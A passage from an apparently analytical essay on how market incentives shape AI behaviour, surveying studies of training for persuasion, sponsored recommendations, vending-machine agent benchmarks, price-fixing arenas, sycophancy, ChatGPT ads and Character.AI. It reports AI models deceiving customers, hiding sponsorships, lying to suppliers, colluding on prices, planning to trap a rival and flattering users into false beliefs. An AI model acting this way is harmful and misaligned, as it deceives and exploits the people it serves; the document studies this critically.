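The findings on fairness depend much more on people dealing with other people. Enke suggests that people may learn to trust strangers by repeatedly gaining from trade with them, or may learn it from the laws and institutions associated with markets. His results lean towards the first explanation, since the link with markets remained after he allowed for institutions. If that is right, someone whose AI does all their buying and selling would not learn to trust strangers this way.

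Markets' effect on values also depends on reputation and on buyers and sellers having roughly equal wits. The people in Henrich's games were fair to anonymous partners even with no reputation at stake, but they had probably learned to be fair in places where cheats lost business. An AI seller that can return under a new name has less to lose by cheating. And if sellers' AIs regularly outwit a buyer, the buyer may reasonably conclude that strangers can't be trusted.

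The evidence on democracy has the same limit as the example of Norway, since it comes from countries whose governments still needed their citizens' work and taxes.

Values that people learned from trade might outlast that trade for a while. Enke's evidence comes from stories handed down over generations, and parents can keep teaching fairness after their jobs and shopping have changed. AI could change how people trade much faster than these values change.

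## What AI systems do when trained or told to win in markets

An AI seller might mislead customers because its training rewarded misleading pitches, or because its owner told it to make money and misleading people was a way to do that. An owner can rewrite an instruction in a minute, but doing so may not remove a habit learned in training. Researchers have tested both causes, mostly on simulated customers.

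### Training a model on what wins

For *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. ("8B" means 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.) The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay true to the source in all three tasks.

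The audience was also AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two versions of a message, gave its thoughts and picked one. In one training method, the model being trained learned to imitate the versions that most characters preferred and the reasoning it had written before each one. A second method also trained it to predict the characters' thoughts, to help it learn why a version had won.

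Each trained model then wrote messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and GPT-4o checked them for five kinds of harm. The table shows the share of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training with the second method.

| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
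| Invented figures in speeches | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Invented figures in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where invented figures became rarer even though the posts won more often. The simpler training method moved each measure in the same direction.

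The relative increases sound more alarming than the absolute ones. The share of Qwen's posts with invented figures rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, an increase of 188.6%. With the simpler method, Qwen's misleading pitches rose by 57.1%, from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15. Small shares can still matter to a company that sends many messages. In ten million posts, Qwen's increase would mean roughly 300,000 more with invented figures.

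The paper's abstract also pairs some figures that come from different versions of the models. It puts a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the version of Llama that gained 6.3% in sales had a rise of only 5.7% in misleading pitches, and the 14.0% rise came from a version that gained 5.9% in sales. For elections, the 4.9% gain is Llama's, while the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism come from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4%. The social media figures all come from one model.

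Calling these gains "sales" is misleading, because every character had to choose one of two pitches and couldn't decline to buy. Equally good models would each win 50% of the time, and the trained Llama won about 56%. If both sellers trained their models this way, they might each return to 50%, with more misleading pitches and no extra sales.

El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products. Like the characters, the participants preferred the trained Llama's version, picking it in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%.

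### How much the harm figures show

The checks for harm were crude. The disinformation check flagged any figure missing from the source, such as a death toll of 80 where the article reported at least 78. It would have missed a false story with no numbers. The populism check looked for phrases like "take back". El and Zou count such language as a harm because it oversimplifies and divides, but a voter with a real grievance might disagree. Misleading pitches are the clearest harm of the five. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

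The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misleading pitches and populist speeches increased again for both models and both training methods. But invented figures in speeches didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Across all combinations of model, training method and harm, 13 of 20 rates rose with this audience, compared with 18 with the first. The trained models still won more often than the originals, so the harm depends partly on what an audience rewards.

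Another weakness is that El and Zou compared the trained models only with the originals, not with a copy trained on randomly chosen messages. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even extra training on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so some of the increase might have happened without any competition.

Simulated buyers also can't punish a lie, because they never receive the watch case and so can't return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that training on real people's feedback might therefore reduce the harm. But they point out that people may soon have AI agents shop for them, and a simulated buyer is a fairly realistic stand-in for such an agent. Market discipline would then depend on whether the shopping agents checked sellers' claims.

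### Telling a model to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 existing models new instructions without changing their training. The instructions made each model an assistant on a travel site and suggested that it prioritize airlines that paid the site a commission. A model could decline to follow this suggestion. A customer then asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

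Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

The models also treated customers differently according to how rich they seemed. Wu and colleagues hinted at wealth through details such as the customer's job. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of the customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 62 percentage points, while Claude 4.5 Opus had almost none. This means the models served some customers' interests less well than others' when they asked for the same help, and the customers had no way of knowing it. One possible defense of the gap is that a few hundred dollars matter less to a rich customer.

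Some models treated poorer customers worse. In another test, customers asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. When they reasoned before answering, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 Next mentioned a sponsored alternative to more than half of the poorer customers and 31% of the richer ones.

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights in that test. The models misled customers mainly by leaving out information. When they mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never disclosed the sponsorship, even though it was among the least likely to recommend the expensive flight.

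In the test with the worst results, a customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The models had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models suggested the lenders in at least 60% of trials. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1%, so a developer can evidently build a model that refuses.

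### What a customer can do about it

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests on ten open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. The researchers then added a short request to the customer's message, asking the assistant to put every flight in a neutral table and pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rates fell to 1% for the open-weight models and zero for the OpenAI models.

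This is less surprising than it sounds, because the request also specifies how the assistant should choose. But a request only to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors, with no mention of price, still cut the open-weight models' rate to 3.7%. Asking the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser worked less well, leaving the rate at 20%.

When the site told GPT-4o to consider only the customer's interests, the model's rate of recommending the sponsored flight fell from 45% to 26%, while the customer's request for a table brought it to zero. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when the site told them to serve only the customer. The researchers don't explain why.

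Most of this favouritism therefore seems easy to override, but only by customers who suspect it. Somebody who urgently needs money is less likely to ask for a comparison table. The open-weight models promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues didn't test whether a customer's request could prevent this.

They also found that the exact rates depend heavily on the grader. Three AI graders gave different shares of sponsored recommendations for the same replies from the open-weight models: 47%, 65% and 71%. By all three measures, the request for a table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations.

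GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have followed the site's suggestion whenever the customer could afford it. Maier and colleagues found that raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% barely changed the model's recommendations, but raising the customer's funds from $500 to $200,000 made it about 80 percentage points more likely to suggest the expensive flight. A system aiming to increase the site's income would have responded to the commission, so it would be wrong to conclude that the assistants were trying to maximise profit.

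### Agents told to make money

*Vending-Bench 2* is a test from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that puts AI agents in charge of businesses. The agent's goal in this test is profit, and its instructions say it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". It gets $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. It has to find suppliers, haggle with them by email, set prices and handle refund requests, and some of the suppliers try to cheat it.

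The agents differ a lot in how they pursue profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra earned the most, ending with $15,515 on average, and never lied. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, but it lied to suppliers and kept goods they had forgotten to charge for. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. It told another supplier that it paid $1.00 for sodas that had cost it $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price.

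Honest mistakes don't explain these results, because Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Lying clearly helped in the soda deal, but the best result came from a model that didn't lie. This is encouraging but weak evidence that honesty doesn't reduce profits much, since it comes from about half a dozen runs per model in one simulated business.

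### Fixing prices

Andon Labs also runs an arena where several agents operate vending machines in the same place and can email one another. In July 2026 it put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 together. Each paid $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

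Some invented sales figures show why such deals are fragile. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day from whichever machine is cheapest. At $2.15, each of the three sells 100 and earns $65. If Sol drops to $2.14, it sells all 300 and earns $192, and the others earn nothing. When they match its price, each of the three earns $64 and again has a reason to undercut the others. This temptation protects customers from cartels, but it works less well when sellers can quickly spot and punish a rival's price cut.

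The arena had nothing like the courts and regulators that are supposed to provide further protection. The agents could report one another to a "management" address, but it never intervened, according to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian account of the test (2026). Opus 5 chose not to report Sol because it considered the undercutting competitive rather than fraudulent. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol asked management to fine it. TechFeed reports that Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with $7,000.

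Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had described it that same week as the least deceptive of its recent models, so a developer's own tests may not predict how a model will behave in a market. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5, but those scores come from games without rivals, so rejecting collusion can't explain the difference.

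An earlier Claude model, Fable 5, went further than fixing prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Fable 5's plan to make a rival buy stock from it, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This is close to what republican philosophers mean by having somebody at your mercy. The rival was a simulated vending business, but a small shop that relied on a single AI-run wholesaler could end up in the same position.

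Sellers can also keep prices high without communicating. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning algorithms could do this in a simulated market. When one algorithm cut its price, the other did too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 also reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went.

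Stephanie Assad and colleagues also found evidence in real markets. In German markets with only two petrol stations, profit margins rose if both stations adopted pricing software but not if only one did. This kind of collusion is harder to prevent than the arena's cartels because competition law mainly forbids agreements, and here there may be no agreement to find. A model like Opus 5.5, which turns down proposals to fix prices, might still end up charging high prices if this can happen without a proposal.

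### Agents in charge of real shops

Real customers have more often taken advantage of the agents than the reverse. In an experiment at the *Wall Street Journal*, one AI agent ran a vending kiosk in the newspaper's offices and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that reporters also persuaded the agent running the kiosk to give away everything it had.

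Anthropic had similar trouble with Project Vend, a small shop that Claude ran in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. Staff talked Claude into giving discounts, and it sold them metal cubes for less than it had paid. Anthropic thought training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to say yes. This is also a fault of training, but the opposite of the one El and Zou studied.

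Later shops have had mixed results. Slashdot reports that Andon Labs' store in San Francisco was losing money in September 2026. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a better start at a café in Stockholm, though some customers may come only because they are curious about the AI manager.

The newest models still struggle to start a business from nothing. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses, such as a translation service and a printer of funeral programmes, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that every business lost money, between $18 and $503, and that the 15 businesses made 12 sales in total. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, but made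 no sales.

The agents had only 77 hours to build a business, and the rules required easy refunds and banned unsolicited messages, which left little room for cheating. So these losses are better evidence of the agents' present limits than of how a successful agent would treat people. Those limits can change quickly, as when results for xAI's models on Vending-Bench rose from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7.

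### Whether training or instructions are to blame

In *Moloch's Bargain*, the models had the same instruction to be truthful before and after the extra training, so the training must have caused the change. In the flight tests, the models' training stayed the same and a sentence from the customer removed most of the favouritism, which suggests that the instructions caused it.

Vending-Bench involves both training and instructions. All the agents are told to maximise profit, but GPT-6 Sol lied and GPT-6 Astra never did. The instructions can't explain that difference, so it must come from how OpenAI built and trained the two models. OpenAI may not have trained Sol on sales, since training a model to succeed at other difficult tasks might also teach it to cut corners.

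Bad instructions are easier to deal with than bad behavior learned in training. A court or regulator can ask a company what it told its assistant to do and hold the company responsible. Developers can train models to refuse some orders from the companies that use them, as Claude 4.5 Opus did when told to promote payday lenders. Customers can also object if they suspect an assistant has been told to act against their interests.

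None of that helps much if the fault lies in training. The company can truthfully say that it told the model to be honest, and there is no hidden instruction for the customer to override. The developer would need to change what it rewards, or test the model for deception before selling it. OpenAI already restricts some training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through its service, OpenAI's system rejected the election data as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media data.

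### What this says about more powerful AI

So far, stronger models have not consistently behaved worse in these tests. We would expect them to if more capable AI traded away more of what profit leaves out. Wu and colleagues found that larger Claude and Gemini models favoured customers more than smaller ones did, and GPT models improved slightly with size. Larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models favoured the sponsor more. On Vending-Bench, the model that earned the most was honest. Developers' choices seem to have mattered more than capability.

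But none of these studies pushed a strong model hard towards profit. El and Zou trained their models only briefly, and those models were far smaller than today's best. In the earlier example of an assistant with 100 units of effort to divide, the first changes helped the user and the serious losses came later. A small increase in harm after light training therefore gives little idea of what heavy training would do.

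Artificial settings could make a model look better or worse behaved than it would be in a real market. A model that recognises a simulation might lie freely because it thinks no one can get hurt, or behave unusually well because it suspects a test. Real companies would also give their agents longer instructions than Andon Labs does, and they would have reputations to protect and lawyers to advise them.

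### An experiment that would settle more of it

A much better test would have copies of one of the strongest current models sell real products to real shoppers. Researchers would train one copy on which conversations led to sales. They would give another copy the same conversations and the same amount of training, but shuffle the sales results so that it couldn't learn what sells. Then they would run each copy under two sets of instructions.

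| | Told to serve customers honestly | Told to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on real sales results | Extra harm here comes from training | Shows whether the two causes add up |
| Trained on shuffled results | The baseline | Extra harm here comes from the instruction |

The shoppers would need to be able to return goods, leave reviews and buy from someone else, since defenders of markets expect those things to keep sellers honest. The trial would have to last for months so that a bad reputation had time to hurt a seller. Researchers would count false claims and undisclosed commissions, and compare how the sellers treated rich and poor customers. Afterwards, they would tell the shoppers all the facts and ask whether they still wanted what they had bought. Anyone the sellers had misled would get their money back.

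Repeating the trial with models of different sizes and increasing amounts of training would test the claim about powerful AI directly. The case against market-optimised AI would be much stronger if deception kept growing even though customers could punish it. If the models instead learned to be honest from returns and bad reviews, that would be the best evidence yet against that case. Letting the sellers compete would also help show whether honest ones lose customers to dishonest ones.

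This would test AI's effect on shoppers. Testing its effect on voters would be much harder, because researchers can't undo an election swung by a misleading campaign the way they can refund a misleading sale. Evidence about collective self-determination will probably have to come from simulations, small trials that measure changes in opinion, and records of real campaigns that used AI.

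## Whether customers reward AI that respects their self-determination

Market pressure protects customers' self-determination only if they notice when an assistant undermines it and then stop using that assistant. This harm can be harder to notice than a missing parcel. For example, someone whose assistant has wrongly convinced them that their sister is lying to them may be grateful for the help.

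### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill or taking advice doesn't count unless it leads to one of those three problems. For example, a sailor who relies on GPS and can't steer by the stars isn't disempowered.

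A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. A Claude model graded each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed that a user was the target of coordinated surveillance. In others, it repeatedly wrote a user's messages to a romantic partner word for word. At the rate for false beliefs, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate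 or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software.

The researchers found signs of actual harm involving false beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and involving actions in about 1 in 5,600. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to complain that "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, since people who regret something don't always return to tell the assistant.

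To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues used over 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models that month, but the increase was too gradual for the release alone to explain it. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. The researchers couldn't determine the cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or they may have had fewer plain errors to complain about as Claude improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings.

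### Why users rate these conversations highly

Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8% of all the conversations they rated. They gave it more often to conversations that posed a moderate or severe risk, whether to their beliefs, value judgements or actions. The paper shows the size of these gaps only in a bar chart.

Timing could explain part of the difference. Approval across all conversations rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, while disempowerment potential was also rising, so the risky conversations came disproportionately from months when users gave higher ratings in general. If all of them had come from the best months, this alone would put their approval about four points above the average. The researchers checked that the pattern held across topics, but they compared the ratings with an average for the whole period. Comparing conversations from the same month would be a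 better test.

Customers seem to object once they notice a loss. Users who showed signs of having acted against their own values gave below-average ratings. But users who had adopted false beliefs, and appeared to act on them, still gave above-average ratings. Market discipline is weakest in such cases, because customers who don't know they were misled see no reason to complain.

Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the ratings may instead reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Most of these users were asking Claude what to do, and people can exercise self-determination by choosing to follow someone else's judgement, as when a patient lets a trusted doctor pick the treatment. One of the researchers' test cases supports this reading. An overwhelmed user with a deadline, who hasn't eaten by 1 p.m., asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells them to stop and eat. Another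 gives the same advice but asks what sounds more doable. An AI grader classed the first reply as supporting disempowerment, though many people would find it kinder.

So some of what the researchers count as disempowerment may be harmless. But a desire to defer doesn't explain the false beliefs very well, because someone who asks whether they are being followed presumably wants to know the truth.

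High ratings are most harmful if developers train on them. Developers often build a "preference model", which predicts which answers people will like, and train the assistant to score well on it. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Picking the highest-scoring of as many as 32 answers hardly changed how often the result was disempowering, so the preference model did little to either encourage or discourage such answers.

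### The model that flattered too much

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and its customers objected to the result. The update, released on 25 April 2025, praised users' bad ideas so lavishly that people posted examples to mock it. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained that the newly added ratings had weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. In a small trial before the release, users had seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers had thought it felt slightly off.

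The public therefore rewarded flattery in private trials but punished it once it was widely discussed. This is encouraging for defenders of markets, because OpenAI reversed the change within days without a regulator's order. But the flattery was blatant, and a milder version might have passed the same trial without being ridiculed.

In August 2025, however, many users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes as significantly less sycophantic. In response, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Some users said they had lost a friend, while others preferred GPT-4o's writing or had built their work around it, so the protests don't prove that people wanted flattery. When OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That suggests the protesters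 were a small minority, although most users couldn't have chosen it because they weren't paying.

### Experiments with flattery and companionship

Unlike ratings from real conversations, experiments can show what customers would have thought of a different answer. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people used either an ordinary assistant, one of two versions designed to flatter, or an objective one. The ordinary assistant averaged 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for the objective one. People also rated the objective assistant less respectful. It lowered their confidence in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary assistant. Some customers may have resented this, even where they had been too confident.

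The flattering versions scored no better than the ordinary assistant, which was already quite sycophantic. Customers therefore seem to reward moderate flattery, and a company may gain little by adding more.

Companies often judge a product by whether people keep using it, but people can keep using a product they enjoy less and less. In trials with over 3,500 participants, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to AIs that differed in how hard they tried to form a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking AI less, yet they grew more attached to it and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health.

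Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with advice. Of the British participants who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks afterwards, they were no happier than people who had chatted with it about hobbies.

It also matters whether people chose to talk to an AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that AI outperformed human partners in short supportive conversations mainly among people who had wanted an AI, although its replies were equally empathetic to those who hadn't. This supports letting people choose. But the study also found that talking to an AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it, so a company that makes AI the default for customer service or counselling may create some of the demand for it.

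AI can also make the alternatives less attractive, as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found. In one of its experiments, 391 Americans described a personal problem and then discussed it with either a flattering or a neutral AI, assigned at random. Hendrycks feared that companions that never require compromise would have this effect. If friends come to seem like hard work, people will be less inclined to leave the AI for them.

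### Influence that people don't notice

Customers can see flattery in a transcript, but they may not notice when an AI favors one side of an issue, and they can't leave over a bias they don't notice. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI writing assistant that favored one side. The assistant shifted the opinions its users expressed, both in their writing and in a later survey, and many of them didn't notice its slant.

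Training an AI to persuade can also make it less accurate. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion most also tended to reduce accuracy. Someone persuaded by such a model may well feel better informed.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

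Advertisers will pay to influence people's choices, so advertising gives an AI company a direct reason to sell that influence. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 with logged-in adults in the United States (OpenAI, 2026). By October, ads were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

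OpenAI has published principles for these ads. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) promises that ads will always be clearly labelled, stay separate from ChatGPT's answers and not influence them. Advertisers don't have access to private conversations, and users can control how far OpenAI personalises their ads. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that OpenAI has safeguards meant to keep ads out of conversations with emotionally vulnerable people.

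The separation is partly technical. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how it works. If someone asks for help planning a new kitchen, one system writes the answer. A second system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads. A language model selects candidates, and an auction decides which ad appears below the answer and what it costs. In the laboratory tests of sponsored flights and payday loans, by contrast, the same model wrote the advice and promoted the sponsor.

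This design protects users from the simplest kind of bias, but OpenAI still profits from both systems. Advertisers pay for most campaigns by the click or aim them at results such as purchases. OpenAI could therefore earn more by training ChatGPT to prolong conversations or steer them towards shopping, even if no ad influenced an answer. There is no evidence that it has done so. OpenAI says users' trust has stayed strong by its own measures, but its announcement gives no figures.

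For now, OpenAI has little financial reason to risk users' trust for ad revenue. At the end of August 2026, its ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, which is less than a dollar a year for each weekly user. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so one who lost trust and cancelled would cost OpenAI as much as it earns from showing ads to at least 240 average users. That could change if advertising grows much faster than subscriptions.

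The separation is also weaker in a newer product. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced tests of "Sponsored Agents", which people can talk to after clicking an ad. A business with something to sell sponsors the agent. People may know this and still give the agent some of the trust they have in ChatGPT.

Customers' preferences may not keep ads honest without a labelling rule. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people compared answers that contained the same ad in different places. They tended to like an answer less when the ad was easier to notice. When the ad was labelled, their preference shifted towards having it at the end, roughly where ChatGPT puts ads. A company could follow these preferences by putting a labelled ad at the end, which respects self-determination, or by hiding an unlabelled ad better, which does not.

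### Whether people must pay to avoid influence

ChatGPT shows ads on its Free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan, but not on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans or on the business and education plans. ChatGPT users with less money are therefore less able to avoid ads. If ads became good at changing what people want, this would threaten equality of standing as well as self-determination, because the rich would be shielded from an influence that everyone else had to live with.

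OpenAI argues that advertising pays for free access, which benefits people who would otherwise have no assistant or a much weaker one. Competition also helps people who dislike ads. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude ad-free, so they can switch to it without paying, although they may face tighter usage limits.

Paying for an assistant doesn't protect people from other kinds of influence, though, because subscriptions can reward it for pleasing people too much, just as ads can. In August 2025, paying customers got the more flattering model back, and the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied took place on a service with no advertising.

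### What brought down Character.AI

Character.AI let people talk to invented companions, and investors once valued it at over $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The bankruptcy doesn't by itself show that the market punished a harmful product.

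The timing suggests that customers put less pressure on the company to change than the courts did. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself, sued the company in October 2024, and the case was widely reported. A year later, about 20 million people a month were still using the service. The company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats only in November 2025, when it faced several lawsuits and growing pressure from regulators. Most of the people who sued were parents rather than users, and their children had liked the product, some of them excessively.

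Lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy by themselves. Companion services are expensive to run, many users pay nothing, and Google had hired away Character.AI's founders in 2024. It is hard to say how much each contributed without the company's accounts. But demand evidently survived, since a buyer bid more than $32 million for the platform in December 2026, subject to court approval, and Character.AI said the service would keep running.

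The sale also shows that leaving protects users only partly, because those who stop talking to a companion can't take back what they have already told it. TechSpot reported in November 2026 that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. The company says that adult users' data will pass to the buyer, but that accounts and data belonging to under-18s will not.

### How easy it is to leave

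Switching AI assistants is in some ways easier than switching banks. Several good assistants are free, and people can use two at once. People can also switch quickly when a company's conduct becomes news, as many did by moving to Claude during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026.

An assistant's memory of you makes it harder to switch to a rival. Suppose a rival is better at supporting your own judgement, and that this is worth $3 a month to you. If you would need five hours to teach it about your work, health and family, and you value your time at $15 an hour, switching costs $75 and takes 25 months to pay off. If you could import your old assistant's memories in half an hour, switching would cost $7.50 and pay off in under three months. Anthropic and Google both introduced such import tools in 2026. A law requiring every company to provide one would increase competitive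 pressure without anyone having to decide how assistants should behave.

Customers with the most reason to leave an AI may find it hardest to do so, because importing their memories into another one doesn't address their attachment to the first. Anthropic found severe attachment to Claude in about 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe dependence in about 1 in 2,500. Some of these users panicked at the thought of losing a conversation. The more attached or dependent users were, the more likely their conversations were to be disempowering.

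Careful customers often protect careless ones. If a tenth of a restaurant's diners would notice bad fish and never return, the restaurant has a reason to serve everyone good fish, because it can't tell who will notice. A company whose AI assistant remembers its users can often tell who checks the answers, so it could give those users frank answers and flatter the rest. Collina and colleagues showed that personalised models may help users whose interests differ, but such models would also weaken this protection.

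### Data that would settle the matter

The companies could use records they already have to check whether people who had disempowering conversations later cancelled more or less often than similar people who didn't. If they cancelled more often, the market would be discouraging such conversations, though slowly. If they cancelled less often, companies would be making money from the problem.

A randomised trial would show why. Researchers could recruit people who often ask for personal advice, since the risky conversations are concentrated among them. Half would get an assistant that readily tells them what to do, and half would get one that gives the same information but leaves decisions about their values to them. Participants would rate their conversations at the time. After three months, they would say whether they stood by what they had done, and choose which assistant to keep. Before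 choosing, a random half would see a plain report of how often the assistant had made decisions for them or confirmed something false.

If people who have read the report still choose the assistant that decides for them, and stand by their decisions, they probably do want to defer, and there is much less reason to say that the market is undermining their self-determination. If the report makes many of them switch, the problem was that they hadn't noticed the assistant was deciding for them, and requiring companies to publish such reports could largely fix it. If people say they want to switch but keep using the old assistant, they are staying out of habit, and information alone won't be enough.

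Researchers outside the companies have begun to study advertising. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. To find out who cancels, and after which conversations, researchers would need the companies' cooperation or a law that required it.

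## Whether AI markets spread wealth and power or concentrate them

Customers can leave an AI company only if another one sells something about as good, and workers can leave an employer only if somebody else wants their work. Both options could disappear. A few companies might come to control AI, or AI might do so much of the work that most income goes to people who own capital, such as shares, land and data centres. Competition among AI companies would prevent the first outcome but not the second.

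### Why one company might end up serving everyone

AI companies would be very hard to leave if AI were a natural monopoly. Suppose training a model costs $100 million, and each answer then costs one cent.

| Answers sold a year | Cost with one firm | Cost with two firms | Extra cost of having two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | $200 million (2 cents each) | $300 million (3 cents each) | 50% |
| 1 trillion | $10.1 billion (1.01 cents each) | $10.2 billion (1.02 cents each) | 1% |

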